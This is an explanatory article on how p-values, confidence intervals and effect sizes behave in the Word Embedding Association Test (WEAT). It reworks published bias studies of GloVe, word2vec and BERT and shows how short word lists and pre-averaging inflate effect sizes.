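# Reporting uncertainty in word-embedding bias studies: when p-values, confidence intervals and effect sizes disagree

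## How bias is measured in word embeddings, and what the three numbers mean

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Software learns these numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near each other, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have tested these vectors for social stereotypes, for instance by checking whether women's names are closer than men's names to words about family. They usually report a p-value and a standardized effect size, and sometimes a confidence interval. These three numbers can seem to conflict. For example, a result can be statistically significant and have a "large" effect size while the confidence interval for the underlying difference is close to zero.

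### Words as vectors

The best-known experiments are in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). They used GloVe, which, roughly, gives similar vectors to words that tend to occur close together. The vectors came from a web crawl of about 840 billion words, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms. Another common method, word2vec, trains a small neural network to predict which words occur together and uses the numbers it learns as the vectors. Both methods give a word the same vector in every sentence, so the vector for a name that is also an ordinary word blends the two uses.

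To compare two words, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

To calculate the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the result, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Some papers use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity and runs from 0 to 2. Both measures use the angle between vectors as an imperfect proxy for how related the words are in meaning.

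The angle between a name and an adjective matters because it can affect the output of programs that use the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word's vector is. In the embedding they tested, European-American names lay closer to pleasant words than African-American names did, so a review's score would shift with the names of the actors.

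Caliskan and colleagues based the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories by pressing keys while a computer times them. If they respond faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, psychologists infer that they associate flowers more strongly with pleasantness. WEAT uses cosine similarities instead of reaction times. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people, so its p-values and effect sizes do not mean what they mean in the human test.

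WEAT became widely used anyway. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) lists adaptations for sentences, images, speech and generated video, and applications to clinical notes, legal opinions and stereotypes in two centuries of printed text. Researchers still run the test on new models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of recruitment, reports WEAT effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 for job postings in two current embedding models.

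### WEAT step by step

A researcher starts with four lists. Two of them, X and Y, hold target words, the words whose bias is in question, and are equally long. The other two, A and B, hold attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w then gets an association score:

s(w) = (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in A) − (mean cosine similarity of w to the words in B)

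*A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2024) illustrates the calculation with four target words. X is "he" and "man", Y is "woman" and "she", A is "boss" and "architect", and B is "nurse" and "receptionist". "He" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the words in A and 0.2 and 0.1 to the words in B, so s(he) = 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other scores are 0.3 for "man", −0.6 for "woman" and −0.3 for "she".

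The mean score is 0.4 in X and −0.45 in Y. The gap between them, 0.85, is the raw difference, and it is still in units of cosine similarity. WEAT's test statistic uses sums in place of means, which here gives 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7. That is just the raw difference times the number of words in a set. The effect size divides the raw difference by a standard deviation:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

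The effect size d depends on which standard deviation is used, and there are several versions. The population version divides the summed squared deviations by the number of words, and the sample version divides by one less than that. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report d ≈ 1.93 for their example. The population version gives 1.92 (they presumably rounded the standard deviation to 0.44 first), and the sample version gives 1.66.

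Published work and software split on the choice. The 2017 study used the sample version, according to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, which carried WEAT over to whole sentences. So does *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018). The Python library WEFE divides by the population version. The R package sweater uses the sample version when X and Y are equally long, but for unequal lists it switches to a pooled standard deviation, which measures only how much scores vary inside each set. On the four words the three divisors give very different answers:

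| Divisor | Its value | d |
|---|---|---|
| Population standard deviation, all four scores | 0.444 | 1.92 |
| Sample standard deviation, all four scores | 0.512 | 1.66 |
| Pooled standard deviation within the two sets | 0.180 | 4.71 |

Using only four words exaggerates the gap between the first two rows; with sixteen, it shrinks to about 3 percent. The gap to the third row remains with longer lists. Statistics textbooks usually define Cohen's d as the raw difference between the sets divided by the within-set spread, and this ratio has no upper limit. WEAT's usual divisor also includes the difference between the sets, so a larger difference increases both the numerator and the denominator. For sets of equal size, the population variance over all words equals the average variance within the sets plus the square of half the raw difference, so WEAT's d can never exceed 2.

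In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) examine the extreme case, where each target set contains one word. There is then no variation within sets, so the divisor is exactly half the raw difference and d is 2 or −2 whatever the words are. When they compared "dog" with "cat" on the attributes "womanly" and "manly", the raw difference was 0.001 and the effect size was 2.0.

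### The permutation test

To calculate the p-value, the researcher divides the target words into two equal sets in each possible way and recomputes the test statistic each time. If the labels X and Y made no difference to the scores, all these divisions would be equally likely, including the actual one. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic exceeds the observed value. It is one-sided because only differences in the predicted direction count.

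Four words allow six divisions, with statistics of 1.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.7. The observed value is the largest, so the published formula, which counts only divisions that exceed it, gives p = 0. That makes little sense when only six outcomes were possible. Counting divisions with statistics at least as large as the observed value includes the actual division and gives p = 1/6, about 0.17. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* uses this more cautious rule. According to the same supplement, the 2017 study drew 100,000 reshuffles, fitted a normal curve to the resulting statistics and read the p-value off the tail instead of counting divisions. Applied to the four words, that method gives 0.049. The same toy dataset can therefore have a p-value of 0, 0.049 or 0.17, depending on a detail that papers often specify only in their code.

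With eight words per set there are 12,870 divisions, and the choice matters much less. Longer lists have too many divisions to check them all, so programs sample them. The sentence-encoder supplement describes drawing 99,999 and then counting one extra as a success, so the p-value cannot be below 0.00001. WEFE also adds one to the count, but its code draws words with replacement, so a reshuffled list can contain one word twice and lack another. Strictly, that is a bootstrap. For sixteen words, the spread of its reshuffled statistics is only about 3 percent narrower than in a permutation test.

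The test's formula permutes the *target* words, although the test was originally described as permuting the attribute words. The attribute words stay fixed, so the p-value doesn't show how the result would change with different attributes. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" more male-associated than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female-associated when they were "man" and "woman". The strict counting rule gave p = 0 both times.

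### What each number does and does not tell

A p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test, including the null hypothesis, were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a small p-value can therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false or that some other assumption is. They add that even tests that don't assume a normal distribution rely on random sampling or random assignment. In WEAT, a researcher compiled the lists of names, often from an older psychology experiment, without sampling at random from all names or randomly assigning names to be male or female.

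People continue to misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or as a measure of the size of an effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret these numbers. In one, 35 percent of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a statistically significant result implies an important effect. In another, students who knew only that a result was significant tended to guess that the effect was large.

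A high p-value does not establish that bias is absent. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) argues that WEAT can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but cannot prove that it doesn't.

Readers use the effect size to judge how large a bias is. The usual thresholds come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large. Sweater's manual page *Calculation of WEAT effect size* says users can interpret the standardized WEAT value the same way as Cohen's d, and *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a Python package for fairness testing, equates a large effect size with "a strong bias at the semantic level".

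Near the thresholds, WEAT's d is fairly close to the textbook d. In long word lists, a textbook d of 0.8 corresponds to a WEAT d of about 0.74. The two diverge at higher values, and a textbook d of 6 corresponds to a WEAT d of 1.9. *Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, says that researchers very often do not identify which kind of d they report. WEAT's d is another kind that could be confused with the others.

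The effect size d measures separation relative to spread. It can be large because the two sets lie far apart or because the scores within each set barely vary, and d alone does not show which. Two examples from software documentation, both with eight words per target set, illustrate this. WEFE's manual compares female and male terms on family and career words in a small test embedding. The statistic is 0.463, so the raw difference is 0.463/8, or about 0.058, with an effect size of 0.45 and a p-value of 0.19. *Replication*, a page of R code that reruns the 2017 tests, compares young and old people's names on pleasant and unpleasant words. The statistic is 0.381 and the raw difference about 0.048, with an effect size of 1.21 and a p-value of 0.004. The second example has a smaller raw difference in cosine similarity but an effect size nearly three times as large, because the name scores have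 a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with about 0.13 for the gender terms.

Standardizing is meant to do this, and there is a case for it, since a cosine difference of 0.05 may be large in one embedding and negligible in another. But a "large" effect then means that the two sets of words are well separated relative to the spread of their scores, which can be true even when the difference in cosine is small.

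Finally, a confidence interval is a range of values for a quantity, and it can be given in the quantity's own units. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples, provided its assumptions hold. Any one interval either contains the true value or does not, so it is an error to say that it has a 95 percent chance of containing it. Experts make this error about as often as beginners. In one survey that Lytsy and colleagues review, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4, and only about 2 percent rejected all six. Researchers who want a range with a 95 percent probability of containing the true value need a Bayesian posterior interval, which requires a further assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in.

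An interval in cosine units shows how small or how large the raw difference might be. However, there is no convention like Cohen's for cosine similarity, so one cannot tell from the interval alone whether 0.03 is a small or a large difference.

### Why a p-value and its own interval cannot disagree

A significant p-value does not conflict with a confidence interval near zero. Greenland and colleagues explain how the two are built from the same parts. A test can take any value as its hypothesis, not just zero, and each value gets its own p-value. The 95% interval is the set of values whose p-value is above 0.05. Zero therefore falls outside the interval exactly when the p-value for zero difference is below 0.05 (leaving aside ties at exactly 0.05).

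In one of their examples, two trials both find a difference of 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the less precise trial, p is 0.13 and the interval runs from −0.92 to 6.92, which includes zero. In the more precise trial, p is 0.003 and the interval runs from 1.04 to 4.96.

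The same construction works for a permutation test. The analyst subtracts some amount from the score of every word in X, reruns the test, and keeps the amounts that the test does not reject. These amounts form an interval for the raw difference, in cosine units, that agrees with the permutation p-value by construction. The four words of the toy example allow only six divisions, so a two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/6. The test therefore rejects nothing, and the 95% interval covers every possible value, even though the effect size is 1.92 on a scale that ends at 2.

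A WEAT p-value and a confidence interval can seem to contradict each other because the p-value is one-sided by default, while most published intervals are two-sided. When the reshuffled statistics are symmetric, as they are for sets of equal size, a one-sided p of 0.03 corresponds to a two-sided p of 0.06, and the matching 95% interval just includes zero. Doubling the p-value or reporting a 90% interval makes them agree.

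A small p-value is compatible with an interval that excludes zero but lies very close to it. Real disagreement may arise because the interval is in cosine units and the effect size is in standard deviations, which can differ as much as the two documentation examples do. It may also arise because the p-value and the interval come from different tests, one of which uses whole words as its sample and the other single pairs of words.

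Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak computed all three numbers for one small simulated sample. The WEAT effect size was 1.27, well above Cohen's threshold for a "large" effect, and the permutation p-value was about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean cosine distance between the two sets of target words ran from 0.0052 to 0.061.

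## The ten tests of 2017: how list length ties the effect size to the p-value

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests in the study that introduced WEAT, and four of them gave effect sizes between 1.06 and 1.38 with reported p-values of 0.01 or 0.018. An effect size of 1.27 with a p-value of about 0.01 would be similar to these results. Such pairs are common because the word lists are short. For a given number of words, the effect size nearly determines the p-value, so describing a result as both "significant" and "large" often reports the same finding twice.

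### The ten results

The words in each test come from psychology, mostly from Implicit Association Tests with published word lists. Two tests, flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, check that the method detects harmless associations. Three tests compare European-American with African-American names, and two of these use names from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the name. They found that European-American candidates were 50 percent more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues dropped the African-American names that were too rare in the web text and deleted an equal number of European-American names at random.

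| Target sets; attributes | Words per target set | Human d | WEAT d | Reported p | p from d and list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| European-American, African-American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
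| The same, with names from the résumé experiment | 16 | none | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with a shorter list of attributes | 16 | none | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Male, female names; career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Math, arts; male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Science, arts; male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 0.007 |
| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 0.008 |
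| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | 0.008 |

Caliskan and colleagues rounded their p-values up, mostly to the next power of ten. The last column uses nothing but d and the number of words, through a formula derived below. (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give the range of effect sizes as "2.06 to 1.81", where the first figure is a misprint for 1.06.)

All ten effect sizes lie above 0.8, Cohen's threshold for "large", and Caliskan and colleagues describe the statistical and substantive significance of their results as "uniformly high". These effect sizes are not directly comparable with those of human studies, as they note in the table's caption, but they also quote Cohen's thresholds when they introduce the human results, which helps explain why readers compare the two. They explain in their supplement that measuring associations in text is roughly like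 measuring the average association across everyone who wrote it, with no way to see how much those people differ. WEAT's d instead divides by the spread between words, which is a different quantity from the spread in human reaction times.

The table supports this. The career-and-family test has the smallest human effect of the eight, 0.72, and the largest WEAT effect, 1.81. The WEAT effect is two and a half times the human one, but that ratio doesn't measure how sexist the web is compared with the people who took the test online.

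### The effect size is twice a correlation

WEAT's d is a familiar statistic in disguise. Give every word in X the label +1 and every word in Y the label −1. With n words in each set, the labels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r between label and association score is then the average of label times score, divided by the population standard deviation σ of the scores:

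r = (sum of s over X − sum of s over Y) / (2nσ) = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (2σ) = d/2

So d = 2r, and because a correlation cannot exceed 1, d cannot exceed 2. The 2017 study used the sample standard deviation, which lowers the maximum to 1.94 for eight words per set. The career-and-family result of 1.81 is therefore 93 percent of the maximum. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, so set membership accounts for about 87 percent of the variance in the names' scores.

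A textbook t-test on the association scores divides the raw difference by its standard error. Written in terms of r, the t statistic is

t = r√(2n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and the p-value comes from a t distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. Apart from r, which is half of d, the only quantity in the formula is n. The size of the cosine similarities has dropped out completely. If every score were a hundred times smaller, r, t and the p-value would all stay the same.

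WEAT uses a permutation test instead of a t-test. Reshuffling the words between the sets doesn't change the standard deviation over all the words, so ranking the reshuffles by raw difference is the same as ranking them by d. The permutation p-value depends somewhat on the distribution of the scores, but it is usually close to the t approximation. For the test on young and old people's names, the approximation gives 0.005, and rerunning the test in R gave 0.004.

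The p-values in the 2017 paper follow d even more closely. Recall that they came from a normal curve fitted to the reshuffled statistics. Over all equal divisions of the words, the raw difference has a standard deviation of S√(2/n), where S is the sample standard deviation of the scores. Dividing the observed difference by this gives

z = d√(n/2)

and the p-value is the area of the normal curve beyond z. This is how the last column of the table came about, and rounding its entries up gives the reported p-value in all ten rows. The résumé names with the shorter attribute list had d = 1.28 with sixteen names per set, while the career-and-family test had d = 1.81 with eight. Both give z = 3.62, and so the same p-value.

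For the longest lists, the normal curve approximates the far tail poorly because reshuffled values of d cannot exceed the ceiling, whereas a normal curve has no limit. For the test with 32 names per set, the t approximation gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, several hundred times smaller than the normal curve gives. The difference doesn't matter in practice because both values are tiny. But a p-value of 10⁻⁸ in such a table is an extrapolation, since counting successes among 100,000 reshuffles could never produce it.

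### The smallest effect that can be significant

Turning the t formula around gives the smallest d that reaches a one-sided p-value of 0.05 for each list length in the 2017 study:

| Words per target set | Smallest d with p = 0.05 | Same, sample version of d | Smallest d with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
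| 32 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

With six or eight words per set, every significant result is "large" by Cohen's convention, whatever the embedding or topic. In the five of the ten tests with lists this short, a significant "medium" effect was practically impossible, so the size label adds no information beyond the p-value. An effect of 0.5 needs about 23 words per set to reach significance. An effect of 0.2, Cohen's "small", needs about 136, far more than any list in the study.

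Chance alone also produces sizeable values of d on short lists. The formula for z implies that reshuffled values of d have a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.5 for eight words per set and 0.25 for thirty-two. When sixteen words are split at random into two sets of eight, d is at least "medium" in either direction about a third of the time. In 2026, Ono and colleagues still presented Cohen's thresholds as the conventional way to interpret WEAT's d, next to a table of the same ten tests with their list lengths.

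Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten tests on a second embedding, which word2vec had built from about 100 billion words of Google News. They report significant and large effects in every test but one. But two of the significant effects, 0.58 for the test with 32 names per set and 0.72 for a test with 18, are below the 0.8 threshold for a large effect. Both come from the race tests, which have the longer lists of names. This is expected, because only with longer lists can an effect be significant without being large. With eight names per set, an effect of 0.58 would have had a p-value of about 0.13 and would not have been significant.

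Only the test of young against old people's names failed. Its effect size was 1.21 in the first embedding and −0.08 in the second, where the p-value was 0.57. Caliskan and colleagues point to the small number of target words and the rarity of the names in news text. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that an effect size of 1.21 with eight names per set did not guarantee a similar effect in another embedding.

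### Why significant effects tend to be too large

When only large estimates can reach significance, significant results can overstate the true effect even if the researcher has done nothing wrong. Suppose the true d for some kind of name, the value one would get from an enormous list, is 0.5. A researcher who draws eight names per set has roughly a one-in-four chance of a significant result, if the scores are normally distributed within the sets. Any significant estimate will be at least 0.85, which is 1.7 times the true value.

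Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, where M stands for magnitude. Their exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. It depends on power, the probability that a study will find a significant result. The ratio is 1.12 at 80 percent power and becomes a problem when power falls below 50 percent. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people in which the first-born children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls (p = 0.015). A difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant, but earlier research on sex ratios had found effects of around 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, significant estimates would be eight times too large on average and have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

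Exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, and the 2017 WEAT study reported all ten of its tests without filtering them for significance. Exaggeration is a greater concern in later papers that test many word lists and discuss only those that gave significant results. The calculation also needs a larger population from which the words could have come. Gelman and Carlin ask that one be able to imagine the study with a practically infinite sample. This is easy for names, but English has only a handful of gendered pronouns, and a list of them may already be the whole population.

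Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, discusses a preprint he wrote with colleagues, which argues that calculating these errors helps neither with designing studies nor with interpreting them. He would rather teach people about critical effect sizes, the smallest estimates that can be significant in a given design. Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations for regular use, though he rarely needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. The dispute makes little practical difference for WEAT, because the table above lists critical effect sizes, and readers can use it to judge the risk of exaggeration without guessing the true effect.

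### Large effects that are not significant

Very short lists produce the opposite disagreement, a large d with a relatively high p-value. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) wanted to apply WEAT to BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, but BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the African-American names. They cut the European-American list to match and, as a check, reran the test on GloVe with the shortened lists. The effect size was 1.012, but it was not significant at their threshold of 0.01. From the formulas above, the p-value would be about 0.06. With 32 names per set, the same effect size would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

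A large effect size can fail to reach significance when the word lists are short. Kurita and colleagues attribute this to the permutation test, but a t-test would give nearly the same answer. They do mention list length when they explain the lost result, but it also matters for their conclusion about BERT. WEAT found no significant bias in BERT in any of five tests, and they took this to mean that WEAT doesn't work on BERT or that the vectors should be built differently. With five names per set, however, d has to reach about 1.4 before p falls to 0.01, and the names test on BERT gave 1.003. So at least that test had little chance of detecting anything short of a near-perfect separation.

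Ethayarajh and colleagues pushed this to its limit, with one word in each target set and one in each attribute set:

| Target words | Attribute words | Raw difference | d | Published p | p counting the actual division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
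| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| dog, cat | actress, actor | −0.075 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| bowtie, corsage | masculine, feminine | 0.017 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| bowtie, corsage | woman, masculine | −0.071 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| bowtie, corsage | girly, masculine | 0.054 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

With one word per set, d is always 2 or −2, because a straight line always passes through two points, so the correlation r is 1 or −1.

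The p-value can take only two values. Two words with scores a and b can be divided between the sets in two ways. The actual division has statistic a − b, and the swapped one has b − a. If a − b is positive, neither division has a larger statistic, and the published formula gives p = 0. If a − b is negative, the swapped division has a larger statistic, and p = 1/2. The p-value therefore shows only whether the difference is positive. "Girlish" against "boyish" gave an "inconclusive" result for door and curtain, but listing "boyish" first would have turned −0.042 into 0.042 and p = 0.5 into p = 0.

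Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that anyone can contrive attribute words to make an association look highly significant, or to make it look insignificant despite a large effect size. The claim about high significance depends on the strict counting rule. If the actual division is counted too, as in the last column, p never falls below 0.5, which is correct because two words can't support a claim of significance. Nothing similar prevents a large effect size with so few words. With three words per set there are 20 divisions, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. A lower one requires at least four words per set.

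Their other objection would apply to lists of any length. In embeddings such as GloVe and word2vec, frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a target word has the same statistical association with "man" and "woman" in the training text. In the idealized case that Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse, its vector then has the same *dot product* with both. Cosine similarity also divides each dot product by the length of the vector for "man" or "woman", so the cosines are equal only if the two words are equally common. The problem is small for pairs like these, which occur about equally often. It could be larger for pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers could not detect it from a small p-value or a large d.

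They proposed replacing WEAT with a measure that avoids both divisions. It takes the dot product of a word's vector with a single direction, such as the main direction of difference across several pairs like "man" and "woman". Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. Some applications, such as grouping documents by topic, may use cosine similarity directly, where vector length has no influence. Removing the lengths also gives each word equal weight in an average over many words. The better measure therefore depends on what the embedding is for.

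### Large effects from bunched scores

Longer word lists make it less likely that tiny differences produce a maximal effect size, but they do not rule it out. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves that d reaches 2 or −2 exactly when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another. The gap between the two scores can be arbitrarily small.

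In one hypothetical embedding with four words per set, every word in X scores 0.11 and every word in Y scores 0.10. In another, the words in X score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those in Y score −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. The raw difference between the set means is 0.01 in the first embedding and 1.0 in the second, yet d is higher in the first, at 2.0 compared with 1.83. The permutation test gives both the same p-value, 1/70, because in each case the actual division of the words is the most extreme of the 70 possible ones.

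The same paper reports a similar result for a real model, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), tested on stereotypically male and female job titles. The association scores of the male and female titles were clearly separated in a small selection of titles and only almost separable in a larger one, yet the effect size was lower for the small selection.

An effect size of zero can also hide associations in individual words. If X and Y each contain one strongly male-associated word and one strongly female-associated word, with the same scores in both lists, the two means are equal and d is 0, even though every word has a strong gender association. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, cite this kind of hidden structure as a reason to report several levels of association instead of a single effect size and p-value. They show that the career-and-family and young-and-old tests both have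 a large d but different underlying patterns.

Dividing by the spread still has the advantage of giving the effect size the same limits in every model, though it discards the size of the gap. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* also includes a proof that the highest possible association score depends on the attribute words, particularly on how far apart the two attribute sets lie in the embedding, so that maximum varies between models.

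### What the test was built to do

Most of these objections concern using WEAT to measure how strong an association is. Caliskan and colleagues built it to detect whether an association exists, and it did that well. They took the target and attribute words from earlier psychological studies, which also fixed the direction of each association in advance, so they had little room to contrive the sets as Ethayarajh and colleagues did. All ten associations came out in the predicted direction. If each direction had been an independent coin toss, the chance of this would have been 1 in 1,024. The tests share words, so they are not independent, but luck is still a poor explanation, particularly for the tests with 25 or 32 words per set.

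A companion analysis in the same study does not use the two-set design. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly the embedding associated each occupation's name with female words and what percentage of its US workers were women. The correlation was 0.90. Scores are much less likely to correlate this strongly with real percentages by chance than to separate eight words from eight others.

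Caliskan and colleagues also write that distances between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, and that their results don't depend on giving them one. That is a fair defence of the claim that an association exists, but it is less help to researchers who later used WEAT to compare models and to check whether debiasing methods work, as Schröder and colleagues note. Suppose a debiasing method lowers d from 1.2 to 0.7 on lists of eight words. The p-value rises from about 0.008 to 0.08. A paper could present this as two signs of success, because the effect went from "large" to "medium" and is no longer significant, but both changes follow from a single drop in the correlation from 0.62 to 0.36. The gap in cosine similarity might not have shrunk at all, since a wider spread of scores also lowers d.

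## A simulated sample with no bias: effect size 1.27, p-value 0.01, interval near zero

To see how WEAT behaves when there is no bias, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak replaced the embedding with random numbers. They imagined two target sets and two attribute sets of eight words each, about the size of the shorter tests from 2017. Pairing each of the 16 target words with each of the 16 attribute words gives 256 similarities. They drew all of these from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, roughly the spread they had measured among neutral words in real embeddings. The values don't depend on the words, so any pattern is due to chance.

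They then listed all 12,870 ways to divide the 16 target words into two sets of eight and computed the WEAT statistic and effect size for each. As their example they used one division that they say they picked because it was unusual. It has a WEAT statistic of 0.39 (two-sided permutation p = 0.011) and an effect size of 1.27 (p = 0.0086). A reader who knew only these figures would think the result as reliable as the 2017 finding on science and arts, which had an effect size of 1.24.

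They plotted the individual numbers behind the example and saw nothing unusual except a few outliers. They also ran ordinary t-tests on those numbers, with 64 word pairs for the X words and 64 for the Y words. For attribute set A, the difference was significant at p = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0052 to 0.061. For attribute set B, p was 0.22 and the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.009. They comment that these differences are much smaller than a reader would expect from such a large effect size.

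The way the example was chosen limits what it can prove. In any dataset, biased or not, about 1 percent of the divisions have a permutation p-value of 0.01 or less, because the p-value is defined as a share of the divisions. A value of 0.0086 means that about 110 of the 12,870 divisions were at least as extreme. Searching all the divisions will always turn up a p-value this low, so finding one doesn't show that the test is too lenient. The example does show how different the same 256 numbers can look in three standard summaries.

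(The two permutation p-values ought to be equal, since d and the statistic rank the divisions in the same order. Rounding the cut-offs to 0.39 and 1.27 may explain part of the gap.)

### The argument against averaging first

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak blame pre-averaging. WEAT averages twice. It first reduces each target word's 16 similarities to one association score, then averages the scores within each set. The permutation test and the effect size therefore use 16 numbers instead of 256.

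They object to this for two reasons. First, an average doesn't show how much data went into it. Ten successes in 20 attempts and two in four give the same proportion, but the longer series is more informative. Second, averages vary less than the values behind them, so dividing a difference by the standard deviation of averages is likely to produce an apparently strong effect, whether or not the data contain anything interesting. More generally, two datasets can have the same averages, and so the same d and p-value, even if the individual similarities are tightly bunched in one and widely scattered in the other.

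This matters most when software compares words one pair at a time. Such a program uses the similarity of one name to one adjective, not the name's average similarity to eight adjectives, so averaging does not reduce the scatter. In the example, the mean similarity to set A is 0.033 higher for the X words than for the Y words, using the midpoint of the published interval. If one takes a random pair from each side, the X pair has the higher similarity only a little over 60 percent of the time, so calling the effect "large" is misleading.

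The arithmetic behind the second objection is short. The standard deviation of an average of m independent values is the standard deviation of single values divided by √m. Single pairs here have a standard deviation of 0.08, so averages of eight pairs have one of 0.08/√8, or about 0.028. The same difference of 0.033 can then be standardized in two ways:

0.033 / 0.08 = 0.41

0.033 / 0.028 = 1.17

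By Cohen's thresholds, the first is between small and medium and the second is large. The second is √8, or about 2.83, times the first, entirely because of the number of attribute words. With 32 words in the attribute set, the same 0.033 would be 2.3 standard deviations of the averages.

The confidence interval changes in the same way. It runs from 0.0052 to 0.061 in cosine units, from 0.07 to 0.76 in standard deviations of single pairs, and from 0.18 to 2.2 in standard deviations of eight-pair averages. An interval that looks close to zero in cosine units can therefore include effects more than twice Cohen's threshold for "large".

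The full WEAT effect size works the same way. An association score is the difference between two averages of eight cosine similarities, so its standard deviation under pure noise is 0.08 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.04. The statistic of 0.39 corresponds to a raw difference of 0.39/8, or 0.049, which is 1.22 times this standard deviation. The published 1.27 is slightly higher because the 16 scores in the example varied a little less than expected.

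The first objection is weaker because, although a single proportion doesn't show its sample size, the spread of a set of proportions reflects it. If eight people each toss a fair coin four times, their proportions of heads have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 20 tosses each, the standard deviation falls to 0.11. Similarly, scores based on fewer attribute words vary more, and a test that compares the scores accounts for this variation without using the number of attribute words.

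### Comparing the same quantity

The interval and the effect size in the example also describe different quantities. WEAT tests whether the X words are closer to A *relative to B* than the Y words are. The two t-tests treat A and B separately, so each covers only part of the WEAT difference.

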